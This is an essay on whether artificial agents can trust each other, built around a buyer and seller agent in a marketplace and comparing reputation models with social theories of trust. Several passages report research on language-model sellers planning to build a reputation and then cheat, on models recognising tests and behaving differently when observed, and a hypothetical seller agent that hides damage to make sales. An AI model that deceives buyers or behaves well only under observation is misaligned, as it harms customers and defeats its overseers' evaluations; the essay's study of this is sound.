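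Deals of unequal value are more dangerous because a seller can build its record on $40 jackets and then cheat on a $400 coat, a weakness Kerr and Cohen call "value imbalance". A can protect itself by recalculating the threshold for each price. Paying without inspecting is best only when the price multiplied by the probability of a bad item is less than the $5 cost of inspection, so for the coat *p* must be above 0.9875, which would take 79 good sales without a failure. Alternatively, A can weight each rating by the value of the deal, as Jøsang and Ismail suggest. If a $400 sale counts as one observation and a $40 sale as a tenth of one, seven good jacket sales bring the estimate only to 0.63.

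Neither measure stops a patient seller that is about to leave the market and no longer needs its record. Kerr and Cohen placed 250 strategic cheats in simulated markets with 100 buyers, 250 honest sellers and 250 sellers that cheated at random. The conditions favoured the trust systems, with buyers who always reported truthfully. The cheats could still succeed without knowing what kind of system the buyers used.

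Language-model sellers form similar plans. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) told ten GPT-4o sellers to maximise their profit over ten rounds and asked about their intentions before they acted. Every seller planned to exploit the end of the market. About 23% of the answers revealed a plan to build a reputation by selling cheap goods and then take advantage of it when selling expensive ones. These sellers had unusually little reason to protect their reputations, because they knew when the market would close and everything they listed sold regardless of their ratings.

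One response is to make trust harder to regain. In the model that Salehi-Abari and White recommend, each betrayal reduces the trust that the next good deal restores and increases the trust that the next betrayal removes, so an agent needs more honest deals to recover each time. But that number rises without limit, and the model treats accidents as betrayals. An honest seller that gets one jacket in 20 wrong would eventually need more than 19 good sales to recover from each mistake, and would spend most of its time below the threshold.

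Another response is to check claims at random and punish any cheating the checks reveal. In one version of the market that Lei and colleagues built, a seller can deposit $8 to back a claim of high quality and loses it if a buyer challenges the claim and proves it false. High-quality goods cost $4 to make, low-quality goods cost $2, and anything advertised as high quality sells for $8. A seller therefore earns $4 per item by being honest and $6 by cheating unchallenged. If buyers challenge false claims with probability *c*, cheating earns 6 − 8*c* dollars on average, which is less than $4 once *c* is above one quarter, so buyers don't need to catch every fraud. The penalty also deters cheating in the last round, because it doesn't depend on future sales. In the simulation, deposits reduced fraudulent sales from about 46 per run to 14.

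### Conduct under inspection

Random checks deter B because B can't tell which sales A will check. For the same reason, the record shows how B behaves when a check is possible. If B sells A a hundred good jackets, each with a one-in-four chance of inspection, that is evidence that this rate is enough to deter B, but much weaker evidence about what B would do if A stopped inspecting.

The testing account faces a serious difficulty because Taddeo defines trust as dealing without supervision, while a cautious agent collects its evidence under supervision. Crusoe barred his door, so Friday's good behaviour on those nights could not show what he would have done with the weapons in reach. If A requires evidence from unsupervised purchases, it has to make its first one without that evidence. Other buyers might supply the evidence, but one of them must have made an unsupervised purchase without any.

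An agent can test a seller by buying one cheap jacket unseen and accepting that it may lose the money. This works for faults that the agent's owner will notice, but not for faults that stay hidden, such as the sale of customers' addresses.

The second answer is a hidden test, in which A observes B while B believes nobody is checking. Jøsang and Ismail mention an early commercial version, in which *Consumer Reports* staff bought from online merchants in order to rate them. A hidden test works only if B can't recognise it.

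Language models may be able to tell when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models as they read prompts from tests and prompts from ordinary use. In all six, a simple classifier could use that activity to distinguish the two kinds of prompt, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The information was therefore present inside the models, but this result doesn't show that they acted on it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a discussion of how far researchers can understand such systems, stresses that a model may detect a test without changing its behaviour.

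Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being observed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports earlier work which found that models move towards what they take to be their training objective when they judge that someone is observing their outputs. It also cites a 2025 study in which Sheshadri and colleagues compared how readily 25 models complied with requests when they thought they were observed and when they did not. Only five differed by more than 1%, but good conduct in a test would not have shown an outsider which five. Tests can also make a model seem less dependable than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for test recognition, notes that a model may behave badly in a test because it detects that a simulation has no real consequences.

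Testers can try to measure whether a model recognises their tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often its language model states that it is being tested during safety tests and in real traffic. The rates were similar, except in a test of attempts to get around the model's safeguards. This is some evidence that most of the tests looked realistic, but only weak evidence that the model behaves the same in both settings, because a model may recognise a test without saying so, as the report acknowledges. Knecht and colleagues, also cited in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, found that such statements have little effect on behaviour in any case.

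A buyer agent has an advantage here over a laboratory because its tests can be real purchases. An order the agent plans to examine closely can look like any other, with the same price, wording and payment, so the test stays hidden as long as the agent doesn't reveal its plans.

### Updates, replacements and new names

The beta model also assumes that B's probability of success never changes. But a shop that runs on a language model can suddenly change if its owner installs a new version, even though its name and record stay the same.

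The usual remedy is to discount old evidence. Jøsang and Ismail multiply earlier counts by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 whenever a new rating arrives. *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) gives the example of five successes followed by one failure. Without forgetting, the failure lowers the estimated probability of success from 0.86 to 0.75. With a factor of 0.5, it lowers the estimate from 0.75 to just under 0.50, so the buyer reacts much faster.

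Discounting past sales limits how certain A can become. With a factor of 0.9, the weights of past sales are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which add up to at most 10. Even the longest perfect record therefore gives an estimate of at most 11/12, or about 0.92. That is enough for A to accept a $40 jacket without inspecting it, but A would always have to inspect $400 coats. With a factor of 0.5, the highest possible estimate is 0.75, and A would have to inspect every jacket too. As ElSalamouny and colleagues point out, discounting the past is a mistake if the partner's behaviour is fixed.

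They compare discounting with hidden Markov models, which represent a partner as switching between states that the observer can't see. Suppose that a reliable seller never fails, but has a 1% chance after each sale of switching to a state in which 95% of its sales fail. After a long run of good sales, A's estimate would be about 0.99, high enough to buy the coat unseen. After one failure, A would know that the seller had switched. This is better than discounting if A knows the chance of a switch, but A can't learn that from a seller who has never switched and would have to use the histories of other sellers.

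Both methods respond to a replacement only after it has done some harm. A marketplace could require sellers to announce new versions, so that buyers could inspect more often after each one. A would then depend on B's owner to announce them truthfully.

Under the beta model, a seller can also benefit from changing its name to escape a bad record. *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models* (Such, 2013) discusses this problem, while Jøsang and Ismail assume that sellers can't change their names. A seller with two good sales and eight bad ones has an estimate of 0.25, and A walks away from it. If the same seller opens a new account, its estimate is 0.50 and A will pay for an inspection. The marketplace could remove this benefit by starting every newcomer at 0.25, but A would then walk away from all newcomers, including honest ones, without testing them.

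## Trust as something social interaction already contains

When A pays to inspect a newcomer's jacket, it has already assumed, without testing, that the listing is an offer, that the $40 is a price and that the photographs show the jacket on sale. Defenders of the social account think that these assumptions already contain trust, and that Taddeo begins her analysis too late to account for it.

### Coeckelbergh's two approaches

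In 2012 the philosopher of technology Mark Coeckelbergh contrasted two approaches to trust. On the approach he calls contractarian-individualist, individuals exist first and then create social relations and trust. The name recalls Hobbes and other social contract theorists, who imagined separate people agreeing to form a society. Coeckelbergh defends a phenomenological-social approach, which starts from people's experience of living among others. On this approach the community comes before the individual, and trust between people already in a social relation is "presupposed rather than created". Nobody fully controls such trust and no formula can capture it, so Coeckelbergh would presumably reject Taddeo's formula whatever power she chose.

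Coeckelbergh counts Gambetta as an individualist because Gambetta's agent calculates a probability and then decides whether to cooperate, so cooperation results from separate calculations. Taddeo's agents likewise have their own goals, and each assesses the other before entering a relation that should benefit it. Coeckelbergh acknowledges that Taddeo lets less rational agents judge by emotional criteria, but he thinks her analysis still centres on individual goals, choices and costs.

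Coeckelbergh includes Luhmann for a different reason. Luhmann treats trust as a solution to a coordination problem, because it reduces the complexity and uncertainty people face when they can't know what others will do. Coeckelbergh thinks that anyone who starts from this problem starts with individuals and asks how social life could arise among them.

Coeckelbergh counts even John Weckert among the individualists, although Weckert criticises rational accounts for neglecting the trust of children and friends. Weckert holds that people tend to see others as trustworthy, act accordingly and leave evaluation for later. Coeckelbergh thinks this still describes an individual who adopts an attitude and then checks it. He rejects default trust as a compromise between the two approaches for a similar reason.

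The approaches also differ about what is uncertain. In Taddeo's account, A is uncertain whether it will get a good jacket. Coeckelbergh thinks that when trust becomes an issue between people, they are uncertain about the relation itself. For example, someone whose friend has sold her a torn jacket may worry more about the friendship than about the jacket.

Coeckelbergh claims that people can assess one another only because reasoning and reliance already rest on a more basic confidence in others. His main evidence is that people sometimes trust despite good reasons not to, or mistrust despite good reasons to trust, and often can't help it. This shows that trust doesn't always result from assessment, but not that assessment depends on trust, since a buyer with an irrational faith in one seller could still judge all the others dispassionately. The best support for his claim is in the work of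 Harold Garfinkel and Annalisa Coliva.

### Breaking the rules of noughts and crosses

The American sociologist Garfinkel studied how people keep everyday life orderly. In a 1963 essay, translated into Russian as *Концепция и экспериментальные исследования «доверия» как условия стабильных согласованных действий* (Garfinkel, 2009), he looked for ways to disrupt activities that normally run smoothly. He began with games because their rules are known.

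Garfinkel distinguished a game's basic rules, which define it, from rules about how to play well or politely. Watson (2009), in *Constitutive Practices and Garfinkel's Notion of Trust*, illustrates the difference with mixed doubles in tennis. The basic rules allow a man to hit the ball hard at a woman on the other side. Club players may disapprove, but the umpire will not rule against the shot and everyone still recognises it as tennis.

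According to Garfinkel, players hold three expectations about basic rules:

- Each player expects to follow them whatever he happens to want.
- He expects them to bind the other player too.
- He expects the other player to expect the same of him.

In Garfinkel's sense, people trust each other when these expectations govern how they treat what happens between them. He writes that a player who trusts accepts the basic rules without question as "a definition of his situation" (quoted in Jarske 2016, *Social Beings and Social Actions*).

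To see what happens when someone breaks a basic rule, Garfinkel had 67 of his students play noughts and crosses with 253 people. The subjects ranged from five-year-olds to adults in their sixties, and from strangers to the students' relatives. After the subject made the first move, the student erased the subject's mark, put it in a different square and added their own, while trying to act as though nothing was unusual. The students then wrote down what the subjects had said and done.

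Of the subjects, 95% treated the move as odd, and 78% immediately asked for an explanation or challenged the student. How much the move disturbed them depended on what they thought the student was doing.

| What the subject took the student to be doing | Subjects | Little or no disturbance | Severe disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing by new rules | 30 | 87% | 3% |
| Joking, testing them, or playing some unknown game | 114 | 31% | 29% |
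| Playing noughts and crosses, but cheating | 103 | 19% | 50% |

Garfinkel concluded that a breach is most disturbing when people try to make sense of it without giving up the rules. The table fits this conclusion but doesn't establish it, because the subjects chose their own interpretations. An easygoing person may be both quicker to imagine a new game and slower to get upset. The scale is also strange, since a smile or laugh raised the score and anger did not. The students who reported the reactions knew the purpose of the experiment, and no comparison group faced a move that was startling but legal.

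Comparing players by how well they knew each other gives the social account more useful evidence. The move severely disturbed 33% of strangers, 38% of acquaintances, 29% of friends and 33% of family members. Whatever the students violated, the subjects had not built it up through earlier dealings with them, because strangers already had it in their first game. But a defender of the testing account could reply that the strangers had played noughts and crosses with other people and expected this game to go the same way. Their expectation would then be like A's estimate for a new seller in a marketplace where 95% of jackets match their descriptions.

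Garfinkel also concluded that age made no difference, which is doubtful. Of the children aged 5 to 11, 49% showed severe disturbance, compared with 28% of adults aged 18 to 35. He himself noted that the procedure bewildered young children most reliably.

He thought games were a limited guide to the rest of life, because people know the rules in advance and can stop playing. Many of the adults did quit the game without damaging their relationship with the student. He therefore had students disrupt ordinary conversations by asking people to clarify remarks that were perfectly clear. Jarske reproduces several of the 25 reports. When a friend asked one student how his girlfriend was feeling, the student asked whether he meant physically or mentally, and the friend soon asked if the student was sick. Another student's husband said he was tired. She asked whether his muscles or his bones ached,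 and after a few more questions he told her to drop dead.

These conversations failed because one person stopped taking ordinary meanings for granted, not because anyone had lied or broken a promise. Buyer agent A would have the same difficulty if it asked B to define "like new", then "worn", then "jacket", since each answer would contain more words to question. A can test some of what B tells it, but not all of it at once.

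Watson uses Garfinkel's argument against theorists who treat trust as an outcome, including Gambetta and the sociologist James Coleman. In Coleman's account, an agent weighs the chance that a partner is trustworthy against what it stands to gain or lose. Watson objects that the agent has nothing to weigh until it and its partner share a practice. The objection seems right, and it also applies to the beta model. B's record of 18 good sales out of 20 exists only because buyers and sellers agree on what counts as a sale and roughly on what counts as a good one.

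But Watson says that participants have to trust only that the others are committed to this practice, are competent in it, and trust them to be the same. They don't have to trust one another as whole people, so A can trust B in all these ways and still inspect the jacket.

The subjects who accused the students of cheating show how much Garfinkel's kind of trust differs from Taddeo's. They plainly no longer trusted the student in the everyday sense, but they still saw the game as noughts and crosses and the student as bound by its rules. Otherwise they could not have called it cheating. Fraud works in a similar way. If B lists a torn jacket as "like new", B makes money only if A reads the listing as a genuine offer, so the swindle depends on an existing practice of buying and selling. Garfinkel's kind of trust may well be a condition of any sale, including a fraudulent one, so A can't use it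 to work out whether a particular sale is honest.

Garfinkel gives the constitutive reading some content by explaining what makes an interaction social in terms of three expectations about rules. We can describe these expectations without using the word "trust", and he shows what happens when someone violates them. The claim that joint action depends on such expectations is therefore not true merely by definition. But Garfinkel chose to call them "trust", and Taddeo could accept the claim and keep the word for something else.

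### Coliva's argument that trust comes before inquiry

Garfinkel had set out an earlier version of his argument in 1960, in *Notes on language games as a source of methods*, which drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that words get their meaning from shared activities. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, also starts from Wittgenstein, but from his late notes *On Certainty*. Wittgenstein observed there that inquiry always leaves some things unquestioned, such as that physical objects exist or that the earth has existed for a long time. He compared them to the hinges of a door, which must stay in place for the door to turn. For example, a historian who doubted that the earth existed before last week could not treat an old letter as evidence about the past.

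Coliva calls the attitude people take to such hinges "hinge trust". She describes it as a stance of openness and unquestioning reliance, and she thinks people take the same stance towards their senses, their memory, textbooks, tools and other people. Her argument that it comes first has four steps:

1. To judge whether someone is trustworthy, a person needs a language and some methods of checking what others say.
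2. People acquire both by taking a great deal from others without question.
3. While they are still learning, they can't yet judge whether their teachers are trustworthy.
4. The trust that made learning possible therefore did not rest on a judgement of trustworthiness.

If a child learning colour words asked for proof that the sky is what people call "blue", she would need other words to understand the proof, and she would have to take those on trust too. Coliva thinks the point applies beyond childhood, because without trust there could be no language or inquiry, and so no meaningful doubt. She adds that if people had waited for enough evidence before trusting one another, humans would have died out long ago.

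Coliva concludes that philosophers should stop analysing trust as reliance plus something else, such as goodwill or a readiness to feel betrayed. In her "trust-first" framework, trust is a basic notion that helps to explain other notions, such as being a loyal friend or someone who keeps their word. For example, Coliva trusts her daughter to put water on for pasta before Coliva gets home. If her daughter forgets, dinner is ten minutes late and Coliva feels neither resentment nor betrayal, even though she trusted her. This is a good counterexample to the view that trust always brings a readiness to feel betrayed. It also removes one reason for limiting trust to people. On Coliva's view, a climber can trust a rope, and A's unquestioning dependence on the payment network could count as trust rather than mere reliance.

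She considers the objection that people who trust by default are gullible. She answers that gullible people ignore signs that someone is untrustworthy, whereas people who trust by default stop trusting when they notice such signs. Small children cannot recognise many of these signs, but they also have no way to learn other than by trusting.

The four steps persuasively explain how people become able to test anything, but they don't show that A, or anyone else, must trust a particular partner before testing that partner. In Coliva's own example of hiring a babysitter, the stakes are high, so she thinks a parent can reasonably begin by neither trusting nor distrusting the babysitter, check credentials and references, and trust the babysitter only if these are satisfactory. This is the same order of events that Taddeo describes. Coliva adds that the parent learned how to check references by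 trusting other people, but Taddeo could accept that.

Coliva also says that hinge trust involves no risk, only dependence. She is replying to the philosopher Crispin Wright, who thinks that trust is risky and therefore needs some kind of warrant. Her claim is plausible for trust in the existence of physical objects, since nobody has a safer alternative to assuming they exist. It is much less plausible for A's trust in B, who may take A's $40 and send nothing. Coliva says that trust leaves us open to being let down, and when money is at stake it's hard to see how that differs from a risk. This casts some doubt on her view that people take the same stance towards hinges and partners.

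### Confidence and trust

*Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (Luhmann, 2000; first published in 1988) distinguishes trust from confidence by whether a person considers alternatives. People who leave home every morning without a weapon are usually confident, because it doesn't occur to them to do anything else. People who buy a used car or leave a child with a new babysitter show trust, because they could have decided not to and went ahead despite the possibility of disappointment.

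People also react differently when things go wrong. Someone who had confidence blames outside causes, while someone who trusted may regret their decision. Luhmann adds that a decision requires trust only if the damage may exceed the advantage. A's purchase meets this condition because A could lose $40 on a bad jacket but gain only $15 on a good one.

We can apply the distinction to A by looking at its options, leaving aside for now whether a program can have either attitude. A can pay B, inspect B's jacket or walk away, so its dealings with B are the kind that call for trust. If A's designer gave it only one payment network, A has no alternative to compare it with, and A's dependence on the network resembles confidence.

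Most of what the social account puts first looks like confidence in this sense. Garfinkel's players don't weigh whether to take turns. Coliva describes a stance in which people question nothing and, she says, risk nothing. Coeckelbergh himself speaks of a basic confidence, and he complains that individualists see a choice wherever people trust. If these are all cases of confidence, the social account is right that something comes before testing, but it leaves open whether A's trust in B must too.

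A defender of the social account could answer that the line between trust and confidence is too unstable to support this argument. Luhmann admits that the line moves. People can see a visit to the doctor as unavoidable reliance on medicine, which is confidence, or as a risky choice of their own, which is trust. Elections can turn confidence in government into trust, which becomes confidence again if voters decide that the ballot makes no difference. Similarly, if A's designer added a second payment network, A's dependence on the first would become a matter of trust, even though the first network had not changed.

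Having a second network does change how A can use evidence. A can then respond to a record of failed payments by switching, whereas with only one network the record may give A's owner a reason to complain but A can't switch. Luhmann's distinction is therefore useful here, even if its boundary shifts, because testing a partner helps an agent only if the agent could act differently as a result.

Luhmann's account doesn't support Taddeo's either, because his trustor needs no record of the trustee. Parents who leave a child with an unknown babysitter, for example, trust at their own risk. By his definition, A could trust B on its first purchase. He also thinks trust in partners depends partly on confidence in the wider system. His example is wealthy Brazilians who invested in unneeded apartment buildings instead of industry. Similarly, if A's owner lost confidence in the marketplace's payments,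 B might lose the sale however good its record was.

The essay also casts doubt on Coeckelbergh's classification. Luhmann writes that people have no choice about taking part in the economy or the legal system, and that trust has to develop within a world that is already familiar. Neither idea fits a picture of separate individuals deciding to create a society. Coeckelbergh bases his classification on Luhmann's earlier book *Trust and Power*, which emphasises how trust reduces complexity. Even if the classification suits that book, the later essay is closer to Coeckelbergh's own view than to Hobbes's.

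### Where the first relation comes from

Coeckelbergh says that people must presuppose trust, but also that trust emerges from social relations. If people trust because they are already related, the relation seems to come first. If the relation began with trust, that initial trust did not emerge from it, and if it began without trust, Taddeo's comparison with Crusoe and Friday was right.

He could escape this dilemma by saying that a relation and its trust begin together, so that "emerges" doesn't mean "comes later". He suggests this when he says that people trust unfamiliar robots as they begin to relate to them. But he adds that trust grows as people learn and develop skills in dealing with the robots. Taddeo would also expect this growth, so the example doesn't favour either account.

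A better answer for human beings is that nobody has to start a first relation from nothing. Ess presents the view of the Danish philosopher K. E. Løgstrup, who begins with people's vulnerable bodies and their dependence on one another to survive. An infant depends on other people before it can choose anything. Even Crusoe had parents who raised him in York and taught him to speak long before he met Friday. This is a strong objection to Hobbes's picture if that picture is read as history, but a weaker one to Taddeo, who uses isolated rational agents as a deliberate simplification.

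Even if everyone's life begins with trust, a particular relation between adults may begin without it. Crusoe had trusted his parents, but he still barred his door against Friday. Ess reports Løgstrup's observation that people who haven't met someone tend to rely on prejudices about "us" and "them", which normally break down only when they meet in person.

A shared background can make that beginning easier. Ess cites Annamaria Carusi's work on biologists, computer scientists and mathematicians who collaborated online. Before they started, they shared a framework for making sense of the visualizations they exchanged, and Carusi argues that this helped to "bootstrap trust" between them. Their trust in one another still had to develop once the collaboration began.

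### From people and robots to two programs

Coeckelbergh's examples pair a robot with a human. If the robot seems to speak and act freely, the human may see it as another person and give it what Coeckelbergh calls virtual trust or quasi-trust. A bond may also grow through daily use, even if the robot doesn't seem human. In both cases the human has grown up among people and brings that social life to the relation. When A buys from B, neither agent has that background. Ess calls artificial agents "the disembodied other par excellence", so Løgstrup's starting point doesn't apply to them either.

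One of Coeckelbergh's reasons for treating robots differently from people has weakened since 2012. He held that trust between people presupposes an ability to use language, especially the language of promises and expectations, and that robots lacked this ability. Language models can now make offers and promises in ordinary English, as the agents in Anthropic's marketplace had to. This doesn't settle whether they mean them, or whether they can stand in social relations at all.

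To extend the social account to A and B, its defenders have to replace the human background with something else. At a minimum, the two agents need:

- a common language, so that "like new" means roughly the same to both;
- a protocol, meaning a set of rules that fixes which messages count as an offer, an acceptance or a payment, and in what order they come;
- some way for each to treat the other as bound by the same rules;
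- some way to continue when the rules don't cover a case.

Designers can supply the language and the protocol, but this doesn't obviously create trust. Two simple programs written to the same specification can complete a sale without either representing what the other expects. Coeckelbergh describes a man who counts on his neighbour's radio to wake him every morning, without the neighbour knowing. The neighbour has no obligation to him, because only one of them is aware of the expectation. In the sale, perhaps neither program is aware of any expectation.

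The programs also respond differently when something goes wrong. Most of Garfinkel's subjects tried to find out what the student was up to. A simple program that receives an invalid message rejects it and returns an error, without considering why B sent it. An agent built on a language model is closer to the human players here. If it writes "I'll take it for $40" and B answers "Great, $45", it can consider whether B has misread the message, made a new offer or tried to cheat.

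Whether following a protocol amounts to trust depends on whose definition we use. Garfinkel defined trust by how people treat events and deliberately ignored what goes on inside their heads, so agents that treat each other's messages as moves in a sale might qualify. They might also qualify under Coliva's definition, if a program can have a stance. Under Luhmann's definition, they would have at most confidence rather than trust, unless they could choose whether to use the protocol. Under Taddeo's, they would not yet trust each other, because neither has selected the other for its trustworthiness.

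There are also people behind the protocol who trust one another, or at least have confidence in the same institutions. The marketplace's operator, A's owner and B's owner share a language, a currency and a legal system. A defender of the social account could say that A and B inherit their relation from these people. This is a reasonable explanation of how two programs can do business at their first meeting, but the trust it describes is between the owners, not between A and B.

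The last requirement is the hardest to meet through design. Garfinkel couldn't find a game whose stated rules covered everything a player might do. When playing chess, he sometimes swapped pieces in a way that left the position unchanged, then made an ordinary move. His opponents couldn't say which rule he had broken, but they protested that he was spoiling the game and made him promise not to do it in the next one. He concluded that every list of rules ends with an unwritten "and so on", which players rely on one another to understand.

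Protocols for buying and selling leave similar gaps that a dishonest seller can look for. Suppose the protocol requires B to provide a valid tracking number within two days of payment. B posts an empty box and sends the number on time. Every message has the correct form and order, so the payment system releases the money. If A understands the rule's purpose as well as its wording, it can recognise the fraud when its owner opens the box. To know beforehand how likely B is to cheat in this way, A needs evidence about B or similar sellers.

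## Whether artificial agents trust each other or only rely on each other

When A's owner opens the empty box, she may feel betrayed, but A only lowers its estimate of B. If B had 18 good sales out of 20, the beta estimate falls from 0.86 to 0.83. It would fall by the same amount if a parcel were lost in a storm and A counted that as a failed sale. Many philosophers would conclude that A never trusted B and only relied on it. If they are right, both accounts of trust between artificial agents describe something that doesn't happen.

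### Disappointment and betrayal

In *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Ferrario (2026) points out that we can rely on something without believing it will perform, or even noticing that we depend on it. People rely on ticket sellers, microwave doors and tides in this way.

The usual test for distinguishing trust from mere reliance comes from Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. People who trust "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed."

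Baier distinguishes trust from mere reliance by good will. Customers can rely on a shopkeeper's concern for his profits to keep poison off the shelves, but they trust him only if they also count on him to want them unharmed. If they have to keep buying his food after a poisoning, they rely on him without trusting him. In 1994 Richard Holton argued that trusting someone includes being ready to feel betrayed if they fail and grateful if they don't. He also pointed out that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting the victim, so trust must involve more than reliance on good will.

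The test must concern the reaction that would be fitting, not the one that occurs. A has no feelings, so a torn lining can neither disappoint nor betray it. If the test required an actual reaction, it would imply that A doesn't rely on B, yet everyone agrees that A does. When the test concerns the fitting reaction, it raises two separate questions, whether A is the kind of thing that can trust and whether B is the kind of thing that can betray. Most of the literature on trust in AI addresses only the question about B, because it assumes that the one trusting is human.

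Chen (2021), in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, sets out what a sceptic would say about B. Expecting that someone will do something is different from expecting it of them. If a computer fails to save a document, its owner may be disappointed, but it would be strange to resent the computer, because nobody holds it responsible for saving documents. Chen classifies a theory as one of mere reliance if it requires only a high enough probability of success. A's rule of paying without inspection above a probability of 0.875 is a theory of this kind.

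Chen rejects the sceptic's conclusion, partly because people now depend so heavily on AI systems that a failure is more likely to feel like a betrayal. He concedes that dependence isn't enough, since people are vulnerable to tornadoes and don't resent them. He adds that AI systems, unlike tornadoes, get purposes from the people who design and use them. But an alarm clock also gets its purpose from people, so having such a purpose doesn't show that resentment would be fitting.

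The test has weaknesses even when applied to people. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* calls Baier the "innocent progenitor" of the idea that every breach of trust is a betrayal, because later writers dropped her words "or at least let down". Coliva's daughter, who forgot to put the pasta water on, broke her mother's trust without betraying her. The philosopher Katherine Hawley gives an example of betrayal without trust. Jesus knew that Judas would betray him, so he can't have trusted Judas to be loyal. If betrayal and broken trust can each occur without the other, A's lack of feelings doesn't settle whether it trusts B.

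### Predictability

In *What Is the Model of Trust for Multi-agent Systems?*, Durante (2010) sets out two hypotheses about artificial agents and defends the second. The first is that people can only rely on these agents, because trust requires a human relation and what matters in a digital system is that it behaves predictably. The second is that trust can apply to them, because it doesn't require human contact and because agents that communicate and adapt to one another always leave some outcomes unpredictable.

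Durante argues that unpredictability counts in favour of trust because trust needs incomplete information. If A could read B's code and prove that B lists only undamaged jackets, A would depend on B as people depend on a calculator. Durante quotes the computer scientists Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, who would prefer artificial agents to be "boringly predictable", but developers who fully achieved this would leave no room for trust.

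Durante uses the example of a producer hiring a band to show when trust is needed. If she needs a certain number of concerts over the year, a contract can compensate her for any the band misses. If she needs a particular concert to go ahead even when the band is unfit to play, she can have it mime to a recording. But if she wants to show that the band is great live, neither arrangement helps, and she has to trust the musicians. A's situation is often like the first case, because a refund would let it buy another jacket. But if its owner is flying to Norway tomorrow and there is no time for an inspection, a refund won't get her a jacket in time, and A has to depend on B.

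But unpredictability can't be sufficient, because the weather on the delivery route is also unpredictable. Durante therefore borrows a further condition from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, that the agent could have acted differently had it chosen differently. Whether a program meets this condition depends on how closely we look at it. A user may think it adapts and chooses, while someone who reads its code may see it only following rules. A could then properly trust the seller, but the seller's own programmer could not. This was a serious weakness in 2010, since publishing the code could apparently turn trust into reliance. It matters less if B runs on a language model, because even its programmer can't predict its next decision from the code.

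The remaining difficulty is that B can't regret cheating, fear punishment or meet A in person. Durante answers that regret serves as a public admission of failure, and that a third party can publish the failure instead. A sanction can likewise work without fear, by reducing an agent's opportunities to act, as when a marketplace lets a seller list fewer goods after each complaint. These substitutes protect later buyers, but a record of B's failures only partly replaces regret, because a person's regret can also be evidence that the next sale will go better.

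### Conditions for trust between persons

*What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues, 2025), a dialogue between sociology and social robotics, reaches a more sceptical conclusion. It names four conditions for trust between people and argues that relations between humans and robots meet none of them. The result is not the same for two programs, because they differ from a human and a robot.

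| Condition | Human and robot, according to Wacquez and colleagues | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides commit themselves | The robot can't return the human's trust | Each can depend on the other and adjust to its conduct |
| The trustee could betray the trustor | The robot can malfunction but can't betray | A language-model seller can plan to cheat |
| The trustor submits to the trustee's judgement | The human treats the robot's point of view as irrelevant | A keeps the final judgement, through its threshold |
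| Each can make claims on the other | It would be absurd to demand decent treatment from a robot | A can file a complaint under the marketplace's rules |

Two artificial agents come closer to reciprocity than a human and a robot do, because they are the same kind of thing. But this similarity adds little, since two thermostats are also the same kind of thing. Reciprocity depends on whether each agent takes on commitments towards the other, and agents can keep records about each other without doing so.

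Wacquez and colleagues define betrayal as requiring both self-interest and an intention to harm. This seems too strict, since a human swindler usually wants the buyer's money and doesn't care whether the buyer suffers. If the definition didn't require an intention to harm, some artificial sellers would come close to meeting it. The GPT-4o sellers that Lei and colleagues questioned had planned to exploit the end of the market. A sceptic can still say that these sellers had no interests of their own, because the researchers had told them to maximise profit.

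The condition about judgement comes from the philosopher Lars Hertzberg. When we rely on a person, he writes, we remain the judge of their actions, but when we trust them, we let them be the judge of ours. He adds that we can't trust a person while distrusting them in certain respects. A fails the condition about judgement because it decides which tasks to leave to B and how good B's record has to be. But a human buyer who followed Taddeo's procedure would fail it too, as would most people who hire a plumber. Hertzberg may be describing trust between close friends or between a child and a parent, and commerce between strangers probably never meets his standard.

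The two sides agree more closely about what a trustor does. Wacquez and colleagues say that people expect a trustor to give up excessive monitoring and stop interfering, and A does both when it trusts B in Taddeo's sense. But the reasons differ, since people sometimes refuse to monitor others out of respect, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whereas A stops inspecting B's jackets when an inspection is no longer worth $5.

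After arguing that robots fail all four conditions, Wacquez and colleagues look for a broader kind of trust that sociologists and roboticists could both study. They propose trust as a "pre-reflexive" way of engaging with a situation, in which people act without considering whether to trust. Such trust saves mental effort and can extend to machines and surroundings as well as people. It also explains why people react to some robot failures much as they react to broken trust between humans, even though the robot intended nothing. Wacquez and colleagues caution that much of this evidence comes from scripted scenarios, often shown as online videos, so people may behave differently around a robot at work.

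This broader kind of trust resembles the trust that comes first in the social account, but it is hard to apply to simple programs. A vending machine accepts a coin without reflecting, and if that is trust, then every working machine trusts its inputs. Calling trust "pre-reflexive" is informative only when the agent could also reflect. A buyer agent built on a language model is a better candidate for this kind of trust, because it can question B's messages but usually doesn't.

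### The people behind the agents

An artificial agent's owner can betray someone even if the agent can't. Fossa (2019), in *«I Don't trust you, you faker!» On Trust, reliance, and artificial agency*, argues that people's direct relations with artificial agents are based on reliance, because they consist mostly of handing tasks to technological products. But these products also connect users to the people who design, make, sell and deploy them, so artificial agents mediate trust between people without being trusted themselves.

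Fossa writes about people who use artificial agents, but we can extend his analysis to two agents. A relies on B, while A's owner trusts B's owner to run an honest shop and the marketplace's operator to deal with complaints. On this account, if the box turns out to be empty, A's owner can appropriately feel betrayed by those they trusted. This account also discourages B's owner from blaming the software.

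The analysis works less well when nobody behind B did anything wrong. Suppose B's owner told it to describe every jacket accurately, tested it carefully, and never learned that it had begun to hide damage to sell more. A's owner can still ask for her money back, but it would be unfair to say that B's owner betrayed her. This wasn't an ordinary malfunction either, since B misled A to make a sale. The failure doesn't fit clearly into either of Fossa's two categories, reliance on the product and trust between people.

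### What each account would lose

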